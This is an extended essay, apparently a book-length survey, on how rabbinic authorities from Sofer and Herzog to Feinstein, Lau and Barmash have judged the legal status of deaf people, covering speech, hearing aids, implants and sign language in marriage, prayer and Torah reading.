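Sofer and Hildesheimer differed in how they described what the schools did. For Sofer, a pupil who gained full standing would be like a cheresh who had recovered. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah calls this something of a legal fiction, because the pupil is as deaf as he was before. But it had a great advantage for a cautious rabbi, because the Mishnah already recognises recovery, and recovery does not imply that the original classification was wrong.

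Hildesheimer's image of a hidden treasure implies that the pupils had the ability to think all along. This fits the facts better than the idea that schooling cured them. A child must already be able to think to learn two languages from scratch by watching lips, and no amount of teaching would have produced the same result in a monkey. An existing ability also explains the case of the tailors, who could not be described as cured because they had never attended school.

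But the image can mislead if it suggests that a deaf child needs nothing from others. A child who grows up without any language misses much of what other children learn about people, promises and law. Solomon Luria, a sixteenth-century authority in Poland, had made a similar point about the deaf man in the Talmud who can write. According to Jewish Press, Luria thought the man had learned to write as a child and lost his hearing before he grew up, so his mind never had the chance to mature. On that account, a deaf person's incapacity comes from missing an education, and a good education should remove it. Eichinger's remark that the intellect is there but hard to awaken is compatible with both the image and Luria's account.

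The choice affects deaf people who never went to school. If education cures a defect, they still have the defect, and the old rule describes them correctly. If it develops an ability they already have, a court should ask how far each has developed it in other ways, as the Cracow tailor had through his business. None of the rabbis who favoured the graduates drew that conclusion. Hildesheimer came closest, but he was defending people who could speak.

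## Rulings from Herzog to Feinstein on deaf people who can speak

Hildesheimer's best evidence was a deaf man who wrote for newspapers. Some decades later, Isaac Herzog (1888–1959), a chief rabbi of Israel, had to rule on the case of a deaf man who worked for a newspaper and had learned to speak a little. Rabbi Toledano, the chief rabbi of Tel Aviv and Jaffa, had written a pamphlet arguing that graduates of schools for the deaf were still chereshim. Toledano considered the opposite view so thoroughly rejected that it did not even create a doubt.

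If there was doubt about whether a deaf man who could speak was competent, a court had to treat his marriage as possibly valid under Torah law.

### Herzog: education as a cure

Herzog answered Toledano in his collection *Heikhal Yitzhak* (Even ha-Ezer 2:47), in a responsum that Yeshivat Chovevei Torah translates in part. He began with the five authorities listed in *Melekhet Cheresh*, only a minority of whom shared Toledano's certainty, and asked how anyone could disregard even one of them. Earlier authorities did not help Toledano either, because there were no graduates for them to discuss before Halberstam's generation.

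Herzog then considered the deaf people themselves, who spoke to some extent, took part in everyday affairs and held responsible jobs. The rabbis of the Talmud had described the mind of a cheresh as weak and unclear, and Herzog could not see how that description applied to such people.

Herzog explained the change with an idea Sofer had considered, that a graduate is like a cheresh who has recovered. The sages never said that a cheresh cannot be cured, and the Mishnah expressly mentions one who was. If modern education is a cure, the silence of older authorities proves nothing, since they did not know of it. In the lines Barmash quotes, Herzog called this education "complete healing" and said there was no better proof of the man's sound mind than his own writing.

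That remark about writing led Herzog towards a much bolder position. Maimonides had ruled that a husband who becomes a cheresh cannot divorce in writing even if his mind is clear. Herzog asked why a man whose own writing shows that he has da'at should not count as having it. Even if the Torah had said "a man and not a cheresh", he argued, one could take the verse to mean a cheresh whose writing does not show a sound mind. This reasoning would have helped deaf people who had never learned to speak, and perhaps even Krochmal's tailor. But Herzog called it too great an innovation and went back to the narrower claim about education.

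Even in the graduates' case, he did not rule that they had full capacity. He wrote that he would have said they certainly had it if his opinion were weighty enough to decide the matter, but he left their status in doubt. Barmash attributes this to his principle that a rabbi must rule strictly wherever a doubt remains.

The newspaper worker could probably have done nothing to remove that doubt. Herzog already accepted that the man's mind was sound, but he lacked the confidence to overrule other rabbis, and examining the man further could not have changed that. The idea of a cure also fits Herzog's evidence poorly. A responsible job and a clear piece of writing show that a person understands things, and they would show the same about a deaf person who had never attended school.

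Herzog's fellow chief rabbi, Ben-Zion Meir Hai Uziel, agreed with Toledano. The Israeli rabbi Shmuel David quotes Uziel in *The Deaf-Mute in Our Day* (2016), a Hebrew article in the journal *Tzohar*. Uziel repeated Schick's comparison with a monkey and added a medical reason. He held that deafness is a sign of an organic defect, which points to a weak mind, and that learning to speak cannot remove what a person was born with. The achievements of the schools' pupils were already strong evidence against this factual claim.

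### Auerbach and the eighth-month baby

Shlomo Zalman Auerbach set a low threshold for obligation for people with intellectual disabilities, but he found the status of the cheresh a much harder question. In his responsum (*Minchat Shlomo* 1:34), he admitted that it is difficult to call a sharp and capable deaf man weak-minded. He also could not see how the sages had known to exempt such a man, since they derived the exemption from neither a verse nor a received law.

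But Auerbach assumed they were right, reasoning that they must have known that a person who neither hears nor speaks cannot be regarded as responsible for his actions, however clever he seems to us. He was so certain of this that he thought it would also exempt such a gentile from the seven basic commandments that Jewish law requires gentiles to keep. Sahala reports him as arguing the reverse, that a deaf gentile of this kind is bound by the seven commandments and a deaf Jew can hardly be bound by less. The passage that Yeshivat Chovevei Torah prints does not support Sahala's account, because in it Auerbach extends the exemption to gentiles.

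Yeshivat Chovevei Torah points out that this defence of the sages has a drawback, because if even a brilliant cheresh is not responsible, proof of his intelligence cannot remove him from the class. He can leave it only by speaking, so Auerbach had to decide whether speech learned at school counts as speech.

Schick had said that it was not, because the pupil's understanding is really his teacher's. Auerbach called this "most astonishing" (in Lau's translation) and irrelevant to the present. He argued that anyone could see that deaf people had minds of their own, and that some were better educated than their teachers. This is a good answer, since a pupil cannot get knowledge from his teacher that the teacher does not have.

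Moshe Sternbuch, a later authority, agreed that the schools had improved so much that most people could now talk with their pupils. According to Sahala, he even attributed deaf people's distance from the community to embarrassment rather than inability. He held that they must keep the commandments, but he still accepted Schick's comparison with a child whom an adult supervises, and so left their marriages and divorces in doubt. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a man who understands enough to be responsible for keeping the Sabbath when he is alone presumably does not need a teacher at his side to know what a wedding is.

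Auerbach still had to answer Eybeschutz, who had dismissed as an echo the sounds that only a deaf man's acquaintances could understand. Auerbach's test was whether people in general can understand what the man means when he speaks. If they can, he is a speaker and has full capacity, even if his lips move differently from theirs. If only people who are used to him can understand him, Auerbach did not know how to rule.

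Auerbach had already applied something like this in practice. A scholar had asked him about a young deaf man with halting speech who was very sharp and studied Talmud with a partner. Auerbach replied that he had the status of a pikeach, and Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, another leading authority in Jerusalem, came to the same conclusion. But Auerbach thought the congregation should not call the young man up to the Torah reading, because he could not pronounce the blessings properly. This limits him in one act, as a blind man is limited in some, and does not cast doubt on his mind.

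Auerbach makes the comparison with the baby in his reply to Tannenbaum, who argued that the law must date from Sinai because otherwise the sages had made a mistake about deaf people. In talmudic law, a child born in the eighth month of pregnancy is considered unable to survive. It is "like a stone", so people may not pick it up on the Sabbath, and they may not break the Sabbath to treat it. Such children now survive with the help of incubators, and Auerbach wrote that nobody should dream of applying the old rule to them.

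On this view, the sages were right about the baby. They based their rule on the fact that the child would die, and the ruling changed once people could save such a child. Auerbach suggested that the same was true of deaf people. Before anyone knew how to teach them and develop their minds, perhaps they really did count as shotim. If so, a rabbi who describes them differently today is not contradicting the sages.

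Hildesheimer had similarly defended the sages by saying that they meant only deaf people who had not been taught. Auerbach's defense makes a stronger claim, that untaught deaf people truly lacked understanding. The tailors of Cracow and Jerusalem are hard to reconcile with that claim. They are like eighth-month babies who grew up strong without an incubator. A few such babies would have suggested that the rule was too broad from the start.

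Auerbach left undecided whether a doctor in a country with no incubators may break the Sabbath to give an eighth-month baby a few more hours of life, given that it could have lived elsewhere. A deaf adult whom nobody has taught raises much the same problem. One could say that he still has the status the sages gave him, or that he belongs to a class of people now known to be teachable.

The comparison also conflicts with his earlier explanation. If the sages meant that even a clever cheresh is not responsible, education makes no difference until he speaks. If they meant that deaf people's minds were undeveloped, a developed mind should be enough, regardless of how well he pronounces his words. Auerbach seems to have been drawn both ways. He concluded that it is very hard to decide a question that great scholars had discussed at such length, and also very hard to push deaf people away from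 the commandments.

Yeshivat Chovevei Torah finds it difficult to tell from this what he finally thought. But Asher Weiss, a present-day authority in Jerusalem, wrote that Auerbach and Elyashiv had ruled in practice that halting speech is enough, in the responsum translated by Stein Hain in *Does a deaf person have the halakhic status of חרש.ת today?* Their answer about the young student supports his account.

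### Yosef: the tenth man

Ovadia Yosef (1920–2013) considered whether a deaf man can be one of the ten men in a minyan if he has been to a special school, behaves like a person of full capacity and speaks a little, though not clearly (*Yechaveh Da'at* 2:6). This was a smaller question, which allowed him to give a firmer answer.

Yosef relied in part on *Nachalat Binyamin* (no. 31), a collection of responsa that addresses the same question. It reasons that the quorum is only a rabbinic requirement. The codes exclude a cheresh from it, but *Nachalat Binyamin* takes them to mean the usual cheresh, whose actions give no sign of what he is thinking. A man who has learned to put on tefillin and conduct himself properly does give such signs. Rabbinic law takes account of thought that is visible through deeds, as in the case of the fruit on the roof, so he is considered to have da'at and counts toward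 the ten.

*Nachalat Binyamin* extends the old rule a long way by using it to judge a man's mind as a whole. In the Talmud, turning the fruit over showed one particular purpose, the wish for dew. The rule also applied to children, yet a bright boy of ten who behaves well in synagogue, and so makes his thoughts just as visible, does not complete a minyan. The argument therefore works only if the boy's age excludes him for a separate reason, while the cheresh is excluded only for his supposed lack of understanding. Anyone who follows the formal approach would deny that this is the only reason the cheresh is excluded.

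Yosef wrote, without claiming to have settled the dispute, that the lenient authorities could be relied on for kaddish and kedushah, two prayers said only with a minyan. Schick had also started from a doubt, but concluded that a graduate could not be counted. Yosef reached the opposite result because he gave full weight to the principle that doubts about rabbinic law are resolved leniently. Stein Hain's collection includes a later ruling by the rabbis of Tzohar, an Israeli Orthodox organisation, who applied the same principle more widely. They observed that most questions about a deaf person's status concern rabbinic law, and that it would be an insult to treat deaf people as equals everywhere except in the synagogue.

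Yosef had one reservation, about a service with exactly ten men, one of them deaf. Normally everyone says the Amidah, the central standing prayer, silently, and the leader then repeats it aloud. In this case Yosef preferred that the leader say it only once, aloud, with the kedushah included. If the deaf man did not count toward the ten, the blessings in the repetition would be said for nothing, which is a misuse of God's name. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah notes that Yosef worried about such blessings far more than most rabbis of northern European tradition do. David infers that a full repetition is permitted, since Yosef called this arrangement only preferable.

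It is also unclear whether the man has to speak at all. Yosef's question describes someone who speaks a little, but the reasoning in *Nachalat Binyamin* depends on how the man behaves. David raises this question but does not resolve it.

The ruling did not extend to marriage and divorce. According to Sahala, Yosef thought deaf people today could not be equated with the cheresh of the Talmud, but told people to be strict in matters of Torah law out of concern for those who disagreed. In a later work that Lau cites, he still called the matter an unresolved controversy. Lau remarks that Yosef argued from the authorities of earlier centuries and did not reexamine how deaf people now live. Lau is right, but this may be why the ruling was useful, since a cautious congregation could count its deaf members at once, without waiting for rabbis to agree about deaf people's mental capacity.

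### Feinstein: a decree of Scripture

Moshe Feinstein gave his last ruling on the subject in 1985, the year before he died (*Iggerot Moshe*, Yoreh De'ah 4:49). He was too weak to compose a full responsum, so he told his grandson Mordechai Tendler to write a short statement, based on what Tendler had written in his name about a year earlier, and to publish it as Feinstein's own.

In it Feinstein said that the legal status of a cheresh is a decree of Scripture and does not depend on a person's intellect or on whether he understands what people say to him. A deaf person who can speak in words that are easy to understand is not a cheresh, but one who cannot speak words that most people would understand is a cheresh, even if he can talk with his hands or write.

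Calling the rule a decree of Scripture means nobody has to pretend that intelligent people are stupid. The cheresh becomes like a boy one day short of thirteen, whose learning doesn't affect his legal status. But a decree of Scripture should be based on a verse, and Auerbach had found none. The early rabbis did cite the verse about knowing "that I am the Lord" to exempt the three classes from the Sabbath, but they read it as excusing people who cannot know, so a rule derived that way still depends on understanding.

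Feinstein added that a cheresh should still try to keep all the commandments, and that it is not proper for him to use his legal exemption as an excuse. Sahala reports from the same responsum that a congregation may call such a man up to the Torah as an extra reader, but may not count him among the required seven.

By contrast, an earlier ruling (Even ha-Ezer 3:33) concerns a man who was born deaf and did not speak. When he grew up he received a hearing aid, heard well with it and learned to talk, though his pronunciation was not very clear. Feinstein ruled that hearing through a machine does not count as hearing, but that the man still had full capacity because he was a deaf person who could speak.

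Feinstein upheld one limit, Maimonides' rule (in the laws of sale, on Sefaria) that a deaf person who speaks may not sell land. As Barmash summarises him, he inferred from Maimonides that an inability to hear indicates some defect in the intellect. On this reasoning, a deaf person who speaks can make up for the defect by dealing with other people, but not enough to acquire the sharpness that selling land requires.

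Under this ruling, the man could marry and divorce under Torah law but could not sell his house. Feinstein justified the restriction by the man's intelligence, though nothing in the facts supported that reason. A court might instead defend such a rule as protection against fraud. Feinstein also had a precedent for dropping the restriction. In the responsum on the Vienna graduates, part of which Stein Hain reproduces, Halberstam wrote that the law does not follow Maimonides on this point.

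The two rulings are hard to reconcile. In the first, a cheresh lacks capacity because deafness impairs the mind, and speech repairs the damage, whereas in the second the lack of capacity has nothing to do with the mind. They may also disagree about the man with the hearing aid, because the earlier ruling accepted his unclear speech, while the 1985 statement requires speech that people understand easily.

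### How clear must the speech be?

| | What decides | Result for an educated deaf person | Area of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzog | Education, as a cure for the lack of da'at | In doubt, though he leaned towards full capacity | A responsum in family law, with doubts going to the strict side |
| Auerbach | Speech that people in general understand | Full capacity; undecided if only acquaintances understand him | The commandments as a whole, but no call to the Torah without proper blessings |
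| Yosef | Understanding visible in conduct | Counts towards a minyan | Rabbinic law only |
| Feinstein (1985) | Speech that most people understand easily | Full capacity with such speech, none without it | The commandments as a whole; his earlier ruling excluded sales of land |

Suppose a deaf man edits a newspaper but speaks so indistinctly that only his family can understand him. Herzog would consider him probably competent but treat his status as doubtful. Auerbach would be unsure of his status. Yosef would count him as the tenth man to complete a prayer quorum on a weekday morning but would hesitate over his divorce. Feinstein would classify him as a cheresh regardless of his work as an editor.

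Halberstam had asked for much less in 1861, only that the graduates could speak "a little". Auerbach wanted speech to be clear to ordinary people, and Feinstein wanted it to be clear without effort. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah traces this progression and attributes it to the formal approach. Once the only question is whether a man belongs to the category of speakers, rabbis start to measure his speech against normal speech.

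The test became stricter as belief in deaf people's intelligence grew. Uziel still repeated Schick's comparison with a monkey, but Herzog and Auerbach both accepted that educated deaf people had sound minds of their own. Yet a graduate with a thick and halting voice was more likely to be granted full capacity in 1861 than in 1985. While people doubted that the deaf could think, they took a few intelligible words both as speech and as a sign of a mind. Once the mind was no longer in question, or no longer relevant, the words had to qualify purely as speech.

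This pattern rests on a handful of rulings, too few to establish a general rule. Eybeschutz had been strict about unclear speech long before Halberstam was lenient. According to David, Menashe Klein, a contemporary of Feinstein, would still count a man with halting speech in a minyan and excluded only those who did not speak at all. Feinstein's stricter test did not come from a growing respect for deaf people's intelligence, since he had questioned their intelligence in his earlier ruling.

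A rabbi could also judge a deaf person's capacity by what he could take in rather than by what he could say. Barmash quotes Alexander Samuel Heilprin (1825–1904), a Galician rabbi, on a deaf man who had learned to read, do business and lip-read. Heilprin thought the sages had in mind a cheresh who does not know what others are telling him and understands only what he can work out for himself. An educated deaf man can see what people say and learn new things, so in Heilprin's view everyone would agree that his mind is sound.

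Heilprin's test fits Hagiz and Luria's explanation of the problem, that a deaf person misses what others learn by listening. If that is the cause, understanding others is the remedy, and a pleasant voice makes no difference. But Heilprin was ruling on one man in a case of halitza, and his test had little influence on later authorities.

### Hearing aids and implants

Feinstein's refusal to count hearing through a machine met with resistance. He had compared the hearing aid to a microscope. The Torah forbids eating worms but not creatures visible only under a microscope, because it disregards what people perceive only with an instrument. He reasoned that it likewise disregards sounds that a man hears only with a device.

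Shmuel Wosner, a leading Israeli authority, found this very hard to accept. In the passage that David quotes, he agreed about the worms, since the Torah gave no commands about things the eye cannot see. But the man with the hearing aid does in the end hear, so Wosner was inclined to treat him as a hearing person. He was surely right that the cases differ, because a hearing aid lets a man take part in the life around him, while the microscope rule spares people from worrying about things they cannot see.

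David also draws on older law. Later authorities, including Hagiz, held that a person who hears only shouts, or only a trumpet, is not legally deaf. A man helped by a hearing aid must have some hearing, so he may never have been a cheresh. David also argues from the hearing aid against the belief that deafness reveals a defect in the brain. If a man understands speech as soon as it is loud enough, the trouble was in his ear. David notes that a person who is nearly blind without glasses does not have the status of a blind man when he wears them.

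Barmash describes a cochlear implant as having a microphone behind the ear and a processor that turns sound into a radio signal. The signal passes through the skin to a receiver, which converts it into electrical impulses for the auditory nerve. David rules that a person with an implant counts as hearing in every respect. For someone who has only a hearing aid and does not speak, he reports a dispute and leans towards leniency.

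He ranks the implant higher because it sits in the body and takes the place of the damaged inner ear. The opposite ranking would be just as easy to defend. A hearing aid delivers sound to the wearer's own ear, while an implant delivers electricity to a nerve, so a rabbi who distrusted machines might well object more to the implant. Fleetwood Synagogue's *Halachic Talking Part V* explains that rabbis have long discussed hearing aids together with telephones and microphones, but that comparatively few sources discuss implants.

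Sternbuch is one of them. Some had objected that an implant is not the usual way to hear, and in many areas of halakha an act done in an unusual way does not count. Fleetwood Synagogue's *Halachic Hearing Part I* gives his reply that this rule applies to actions, whereas hearing is something that happens to a person. He also argues that the purpose is achieved because the person hears, and that an implant is the usual way to hear for someone who has one.

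The dispute rarely affects a person's general standing because, as David points out, people who hear with a device nearly always speak too, and a deaf person who speaks has full capacity anyway. It matters more for commandments that consist of hearing something. Some medieval authorities held that a deaf man who speaks is bound by the other commandments but cannot blow the ram's horn for others at the New Year, because the duty is to hear it. David rules that a man with an implant has that duty and may blow for the congregation. On the festival of Purim, everyone must hear the Scroll of Esther. On Feinstein's view, listening through a hearing aid would not be enough, but David accepts it.

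David is stricter about marriage contracts, to protect the wife. If a groom does not speak, or most people cannot understand him, David wants the special contract for a cheresh, which takes its force from the court. With an ordinary contract, the husband might claim at the divorce that he had been a cheresh all along and had never validly promised her anything, and some courts would have to consider this claim. A groom with an implant or a hearing aid signs the ordinary contract.

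David permits people to wear a hearing aid on the Sabbath, even where carrying is forbidden, because it is like a pair of glasses. They may adjust the volume but may not switch the device on or off or change the battery. If someone forgot to charge it and the battery runs out, he may replace the battery in an unusual manner in a case of great need. David allows this because the wearer would otherwise miss the communal prayers, because it is distressing to be spoken to and hear nothing, and because he might not hear a car when he crosses the road.

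## Sign language and full legal standing

Feinstein's 1985 statement left a deaf person who communicates only by signing in the class of the cheresh. Israel's Chief Rabbinate, which registers Jewish marriages there, was slightly more lenient, treating such people as having doubtful capacity. In about 2013, a couple who used only sign language went to register and were offered only what they called a "second-class" wedding. Lau reports that they would receive a special marriage contract and that the rabbi would omit God's name from the blessings under the canopy.

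The special marriage contract for deaf couples had a long history. Din Online's *Ketubah for Deaf Marriage* (2015) quotes a reader of a rabbinic advice website who had found his deaf parents' contract from the early 1950s. Both parents could speak, but the contract used a word for gesturing where the usual text has "said". It also had three signatures instead of two, and he took them to be those of rabbinical court judges.

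Another complaint came from Achiya Kamara, Israel's commissioner for the rights of people with disabilities, who hears through an implanted device. He angrily asked Lau why the rabbinate would not marry him as it would marry Lau. Lau writes in *Marriage Equality for the Hearing Impaired* that the charge seemed baseless until he visited the rabbinate's offices and met officials embarrassed by their own instructions. He found that most registrars gave the special contract even to people who could speak but relied on lip-reading, while some towns reserved it for those who only signed.

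### Lau's three stages

Lau wrote his responsum to persuade the rabbinate to change its rules. In his account, rabbis first accepted deaf people who speak aloud, then those who communicate by moving their lips, and finally those who sign.

Halberstam's ruling on the Vienna graduates is the first stage. The second rests on Auerbach, whom Lau reads as discussing people who sign and move their lips silently. This reading is doubtful because Auerbach was answering Eybeschutz, who discussed a deaf man who did make sounds, and Auerbach asked whether people in general could understand those sounds.

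Lau bases the third stage on a change in what people know about signing. In 1966 Avraham Chelyuk, a doctor who had founded a school for the deaf in Haifa, wrote in a Hebrew encyclopedia that only the oral method could give deaf people a natural language. Linguists have since shown that sign languages have a full grammar and that the brain processes them in the same area as speech. Lau thinks Auerbach would probably have accepted signers if he had seen this research. But the research does not change the fact that most hearing people cannot follow signing, so a signer might still have failed Auerbach's test. Lau also does not answer Feinstein's explicit refusal to count signing.

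Lau is more convincing on the burden of proof. When he asked Israeli judges about witnesses who sign, they saw no reason for difficulty. Courts presume that an ordinary person is competent, and he argues that they should presume the same about a person who signs unless that person's behaviour suggests otherwise.

Lau also sent his question to leading rabbis. Asher Weiss replied that the older authorities lived when most deaf people lacked understanding and perhaps one in a city overcame this. Now, he said, the overwhelming majority function like everyone else, through signing or lip-reading, so they have full legal capacity. He mentioned a group of deaf men in Jerusalem who study the Talmud in depth.

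Weiss hesitated only over the betrothal blessing, and his concern was the groom's inability to speak, not the groom's intelligence. He thought this inability was an obstacle if the blessing belongs to a commandment that the groom is performing, because the rabbi then says it on the groom's behalf, but not if the blessing simply praises God. He preferred the first view, but found enough support for the second to let rabbis say the full blessing if the couple wished.

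Yaakov Ariel, the rabbi of Ramat Gan, also had no doubt that people who sign are intelligent. But he held that their signing is not legally speech, because halakha defines its categories by what is natural and usual, and people usually talk aloud. He still wanted the groom to have the ordinary contract, since a man's own promise binds him more firmly than a document from a court. He also wanted the rabbi to say the full blessing, both for the couple's dignity and because the sages had instituted marriage for the deaf.

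That last reason suggests that Ariel was still thinking of the weaker, rabbinic marriage. He wrote that it should be enough that the deaf person's "category is different for marriage itself", and compared the deaf person's duty to keep the commandments with that of a blind man bound only by rabbinic law. Lau concludes that the rabbis he consulted gave deaf people the same standing as everyone else. This is true of Weiss, but the wedding Ariel offered may have less legal force than any other, even though it looks the same.

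David Lau, then one of Israel's two chief rabbis, replied to Benjamin Lau on 24 December 2013 that deaf people "should be treated as intelligent individuals for all purposes" and that he was updating the instructions for marriage registration. Two weeks earlier, Benjamin Lau had written that the Chief Rabbi supported the rabbis who regard signing as equal to speech. David Lau was more cautious in his letter, where he affirmed that people who sign are intelligent but did not call their signing speech.

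### How signing couples marry now

The new instructions seem to have followed within about a year. In January 2015, Din Online reported that the rabbinate had recently allowed the regular ceremony and contract even for deaf people who cannot speak, if they clearly had full intellectual faculties. This was a large improvement, although hearing couples do not have to meet that condition. In a *Tzohar* article from about the same time, Aharon Katz still called the marriage of deaf couples a "great question" for registrars and for the rabbis who conduct weddings.

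The council of Tzohar's rabbis ruled that a deaf groom should have the ordinary blessings and marriage contract even if most people cannot understand his speech. It noted that the Ritva had considered a contract written by a deaf man worthless, but explained that a deaf man's commitments had no legal force in the Ritva's day, whereas now they are binding. Shmuel David, who answered some of the same questions, would have kept the special contract for a groom who does not speak intelligibly.

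The council worded its rulings on other matters more carefully. It let a deaf man complete a minyan, go up to the Torah and witness a wedding if he expresses himself through a combination of syllables, sounds and signs, as it said most deaf people today do. Accepting him as a witness was bold, since Maimonides had barred even a deaf person who speaks from testifying. But the council did not clearly include someone who signs without making any sound.

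By 2019 the ordinary marriage contract was apparently standard for deaf couples. David Romy, a rabbi whose parents are deaf, said that every office of the rabbinate now gives it to them (Fox, *The rabbi marries deaf couples in sign language*). Deaf people used to ask him why they were "a B and not A like everyone else". He wears a headset microphone at the weddings he conducts so that he can sign while he speaks.

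Even so, the groom says the betrothal formula aloud. Romy meets him about two months before the wedding and has him practise it many times, because Romy believes the bride can understand it only if the groom pronounces it. A deaf bride would presumably follow it more easily in sign. Saying the formula aloud also satisfies any rabbi who doubts that signing is speech.

Neither the Chief Rabbi's letter nor the Tzohar decision deals with divorce. If a man who communicates only in sign language marries in the ordinary way, his marriage may be valid under Torah law. If it is, and a court later follows the old rule that a cheresh cannot order a get by gesture or in writing, his wife cannot leave the marriage. Giving Krochmal's tailor only partial legal standing would have carried the same risk.

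### Barmash: signing as a language

On 24 May 2011, two and a half years before Lau's responsum appeared, the Conservative movement's law committee approved Barmash's responsum, which covers divorce as well as marriage, by sixteen votes to none. It revokes the classification of deaf people as mentally incapacitated and declares them bound by the commandments. Earlier rabbis had admired educated deaf people but hesitated to change their status, and Barmash wrote that the committee would "no longer hesitate".

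She also called it demeaning to judge deaf people's minds by how well they get along among the hearing. Her criticism applies to nearly every lenient ruling since Halberstam's, because each depended on whether a deaf person could talk to hearing people in their own way.

Her main evidence comes from linguistics. Hearing scholars had long dismissed signing as broken speech or crude mime that could not express abstract ideas. In 1960 William Stokoe, a professor at Gallaudet, an American college for deaf students, published the first analysis of a sign language as an ordered system with its own syntax. In 1979 Edward Klima and Ursula Bellugi showed that sign languages are as complex and abstract as spoken ones. Children also acquire signed and spoken languages in similar stages.

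Barmash distinguishes signing from mime. A person miming hunger invents a movement that looks like eating, while a signer uses a limited stock of repeatable movements that differ in the position, motion and orientation of the hands. Convention gives these movements their meanings, just as it links the sound of a spoken word to what it means.

She concludes that signing is "a means of communication equal to speech", so people may use it at weddings and divorces, and parents may use it when they circumcise a son or redeem a firstborn. In her view, the law requires on these occasions that a person show he understands and agrees, and that witnesses see it.

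Barmash cites two rules from the Mishnah as precedent, following Richie Lewis, a rabbi who wrote a thesis on the subject. One lets a husband who has lost his speech order a get by nodding, and the other lets a cheresh marry and divorce by gesture. The rules show that the rabbis sometimes accepted a movement in place of a word, but the first husband can hear, and the second has only a rabbinic marriage. Barmash does not discuss the Talmud's refusal to let a deaf husband order a get in writing, which is a more difficult precedent for her.

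Prayer raised a separate problem because medieval authorities required a person saying the *Shema* to form the words with his lips, even if he could not hear himself. Lewis admitted that no source lets gestures replace this, and argued that rabbis should ask whether they want to include deaf people in halakhic life. Barmash argued that the rule's purpose is to help a person concentrate, just as mouthing the numbers helps someone counting a pile of objects keep his place. She thinks signing serves this purpose even better because it involves more of the body.

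A deaf person may therefore lead prayers in sign for a congregation that signs. A hearing person who knows the language can join and need not repeat the prayers aloud.

Barmash kept some limits, ruling that a deaf person cannot blow the ram's horn for others because it must be sounded with a certain tone and rhythm. She accepted, though, that a deaf person can experience the horn through its vibrations. Her rulings do not cover whether deaf people may testify in court.

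### Reading the Torah in sign

The public reading of the Torah was harder to fit into this scheme, because the reader must read from a handwritten Hebrew scroll. The committee returned to the question on 16 November 2011 and approved an appendix by sixteen votes to none, with two abstentions. The appendix, *Reading Torah in Sign Language* (Barmash, 2011), argues that a reader in a deaf congregation may sign directly from the scroll, and that the congregation may call people up with the usual blessings. If the reader signs from a printed text, they say only the blessing for study.

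In her view, reading the Torah in English would not justify the full blessings, so she has to explain why signing is different. She answers that signing is another mode of communication and gives deaf people access through the senses they have. She compares this to American disability law, which requires employers and businesses to provide interpreters for deaf people.

Many of her colleagues accepted her result but not her reasoning. Abelson, Frydman-Kohl and colleagues (2011), in an opinion also titled *Reading Torah in Sign Language*, held that a signed reading can only be a translation, because the vocabulary and grammar of American Sign Language do not match those of biblical Hebrew. But they saw nothing to prevent a deaf congregation from using the standard blessings with a translation.

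Nevins, Kligfield and Grossman (2011) agreed in their *Concurring Opinion* that signing is translation, but wanted stricter rules for a signed Torah reading. Someone who chants the Torah must say exactly what is written, and listeners correct his mistakes. They wanted signing to be equally exact, with a fixed sign for each Hebrew word, even for near-synonyms such as the verbs for "said" and "spoke". They proposed that experts record the whole Torah on video for readers to learn from. A team that translated Shakespeare's *Twelfth Night* into American Sign Language had needed more than a year. Nevins, Kligfield and Grossman also asked where a signing reader should look, since he has to see each word in the scroll, but facial expression and eye contact are part of signing.

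Dorff and Spitz (2011), in *Concurring Statement for the Teshuvah on the Status of a Heresh*, agreed with Barmash. They reasoned that speech and signing are both one step removed from the written text, since a reader who signs conveys its meaning in visible symbols just as one who chants conveys it in sounds.

The comparison overlooks that chanting gives the Hebrew words themselves, in order, while signing gives their meaning in another language. Barmash's own evidence makes this difference hard to deny, because the linguists proved that signing is a language by showing that it has its own grammar. Nine of the sixteen rabbis who voted for her appendix joined one of the two opinions that call signing translation. Their reasoning is easier to accept, and it gives deaf congregations nearly everything hers does.

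### Proof of understanding, or speech?

Anchelovich separates the question of whether a person who communicates by signing has da'at from the question of whether, if he does, he can also fulfil by signing the commandments that require speech.

A mute man who can hear has full legal capacity, so the duty to keep the commandments, a place in a minyan and marriage under Torah law cannot depend on speech. If a deaf signer lacked only proof of his understanding, his signing would supply it and give him the same standing as the mute man. But a mute man cannot testify or perform halitza, because both require words said aloud. For a signer to do either, rabbis would also have to accept signing as speech. Even then, he could not blow the ram's horn for others, because that requires hearing.

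A rabbi who takes the formal approach can reply that the mute man can at least hear, while a deaf signer lacks both hearing and speech, however strong the evidence of intelligence. On that view, even whether a signer counts towards a minyan depends on whether signing is speech.

The Talmud's rejection of writing is a serious obstacle to treating sign language as speech in Jewish law. Writing can express anything that speech can, yet the rabbis would not accept it from a deaf husband, so proving that signing has a grammar is not enough. One could answer that signing is closer to speech than writing is, since two people sign face to face and can question each other immediately. The rabbis also rejected a deaf man's gestures, but they never considered a complete signed language. Ariel's objection that signing is artificial is weaker if he means that it does not come naturally, because children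 acquire it much as they acquire speech. He is right if he means that most people talk aloud, but whether halakha should follow the majority is not a question for linguistics.

The rabbis refused even a sharp man's written order, which also seems to count against the claim that signing proves understanding. David answers that the rule concerns only divorce, where the husband must tell the scribe and witnesses to write and sign. He finds no source for the view that writing or gesture cannot show that a deaf man owes the commandments, or can light Hanukkah candles on behalf of others. Under Caro's code, the scribe must ignore any husband's written order until he hears the man say it, even if the husband hears and speaks perfectly well. This is good support for David, because it shows that rejecting a man's writing does not imply that he lacks understanding.

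But this does not explain why Maimonides accepted a written order from a husband who had lost only his speech but not from a clear-minded cheresh. The writing is equally good in both cases, so the difference must be the writer's status.

Sahala therefore thinks the Talmud's ruling appears to prove that a deaf person who communicates today by typing on a phone is still a cheresh. He adds that authorities have never agreed on why a clever cheresh lacks standing. Their explanations include a hidden brain defect, a rabbinic decree to prevent confusion between cases, and doubt about his sanity. Sahala argues that without knowing the reason, it is hard to say what would remove the disability. He nevertheless allows that a court might rely on a deaf man who writes complex works of Torah and discusses profound subjects in sign. He believes most authorities today consider deaf people competent but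 remain strict in matters of Torah law out of respect for those who disagree.

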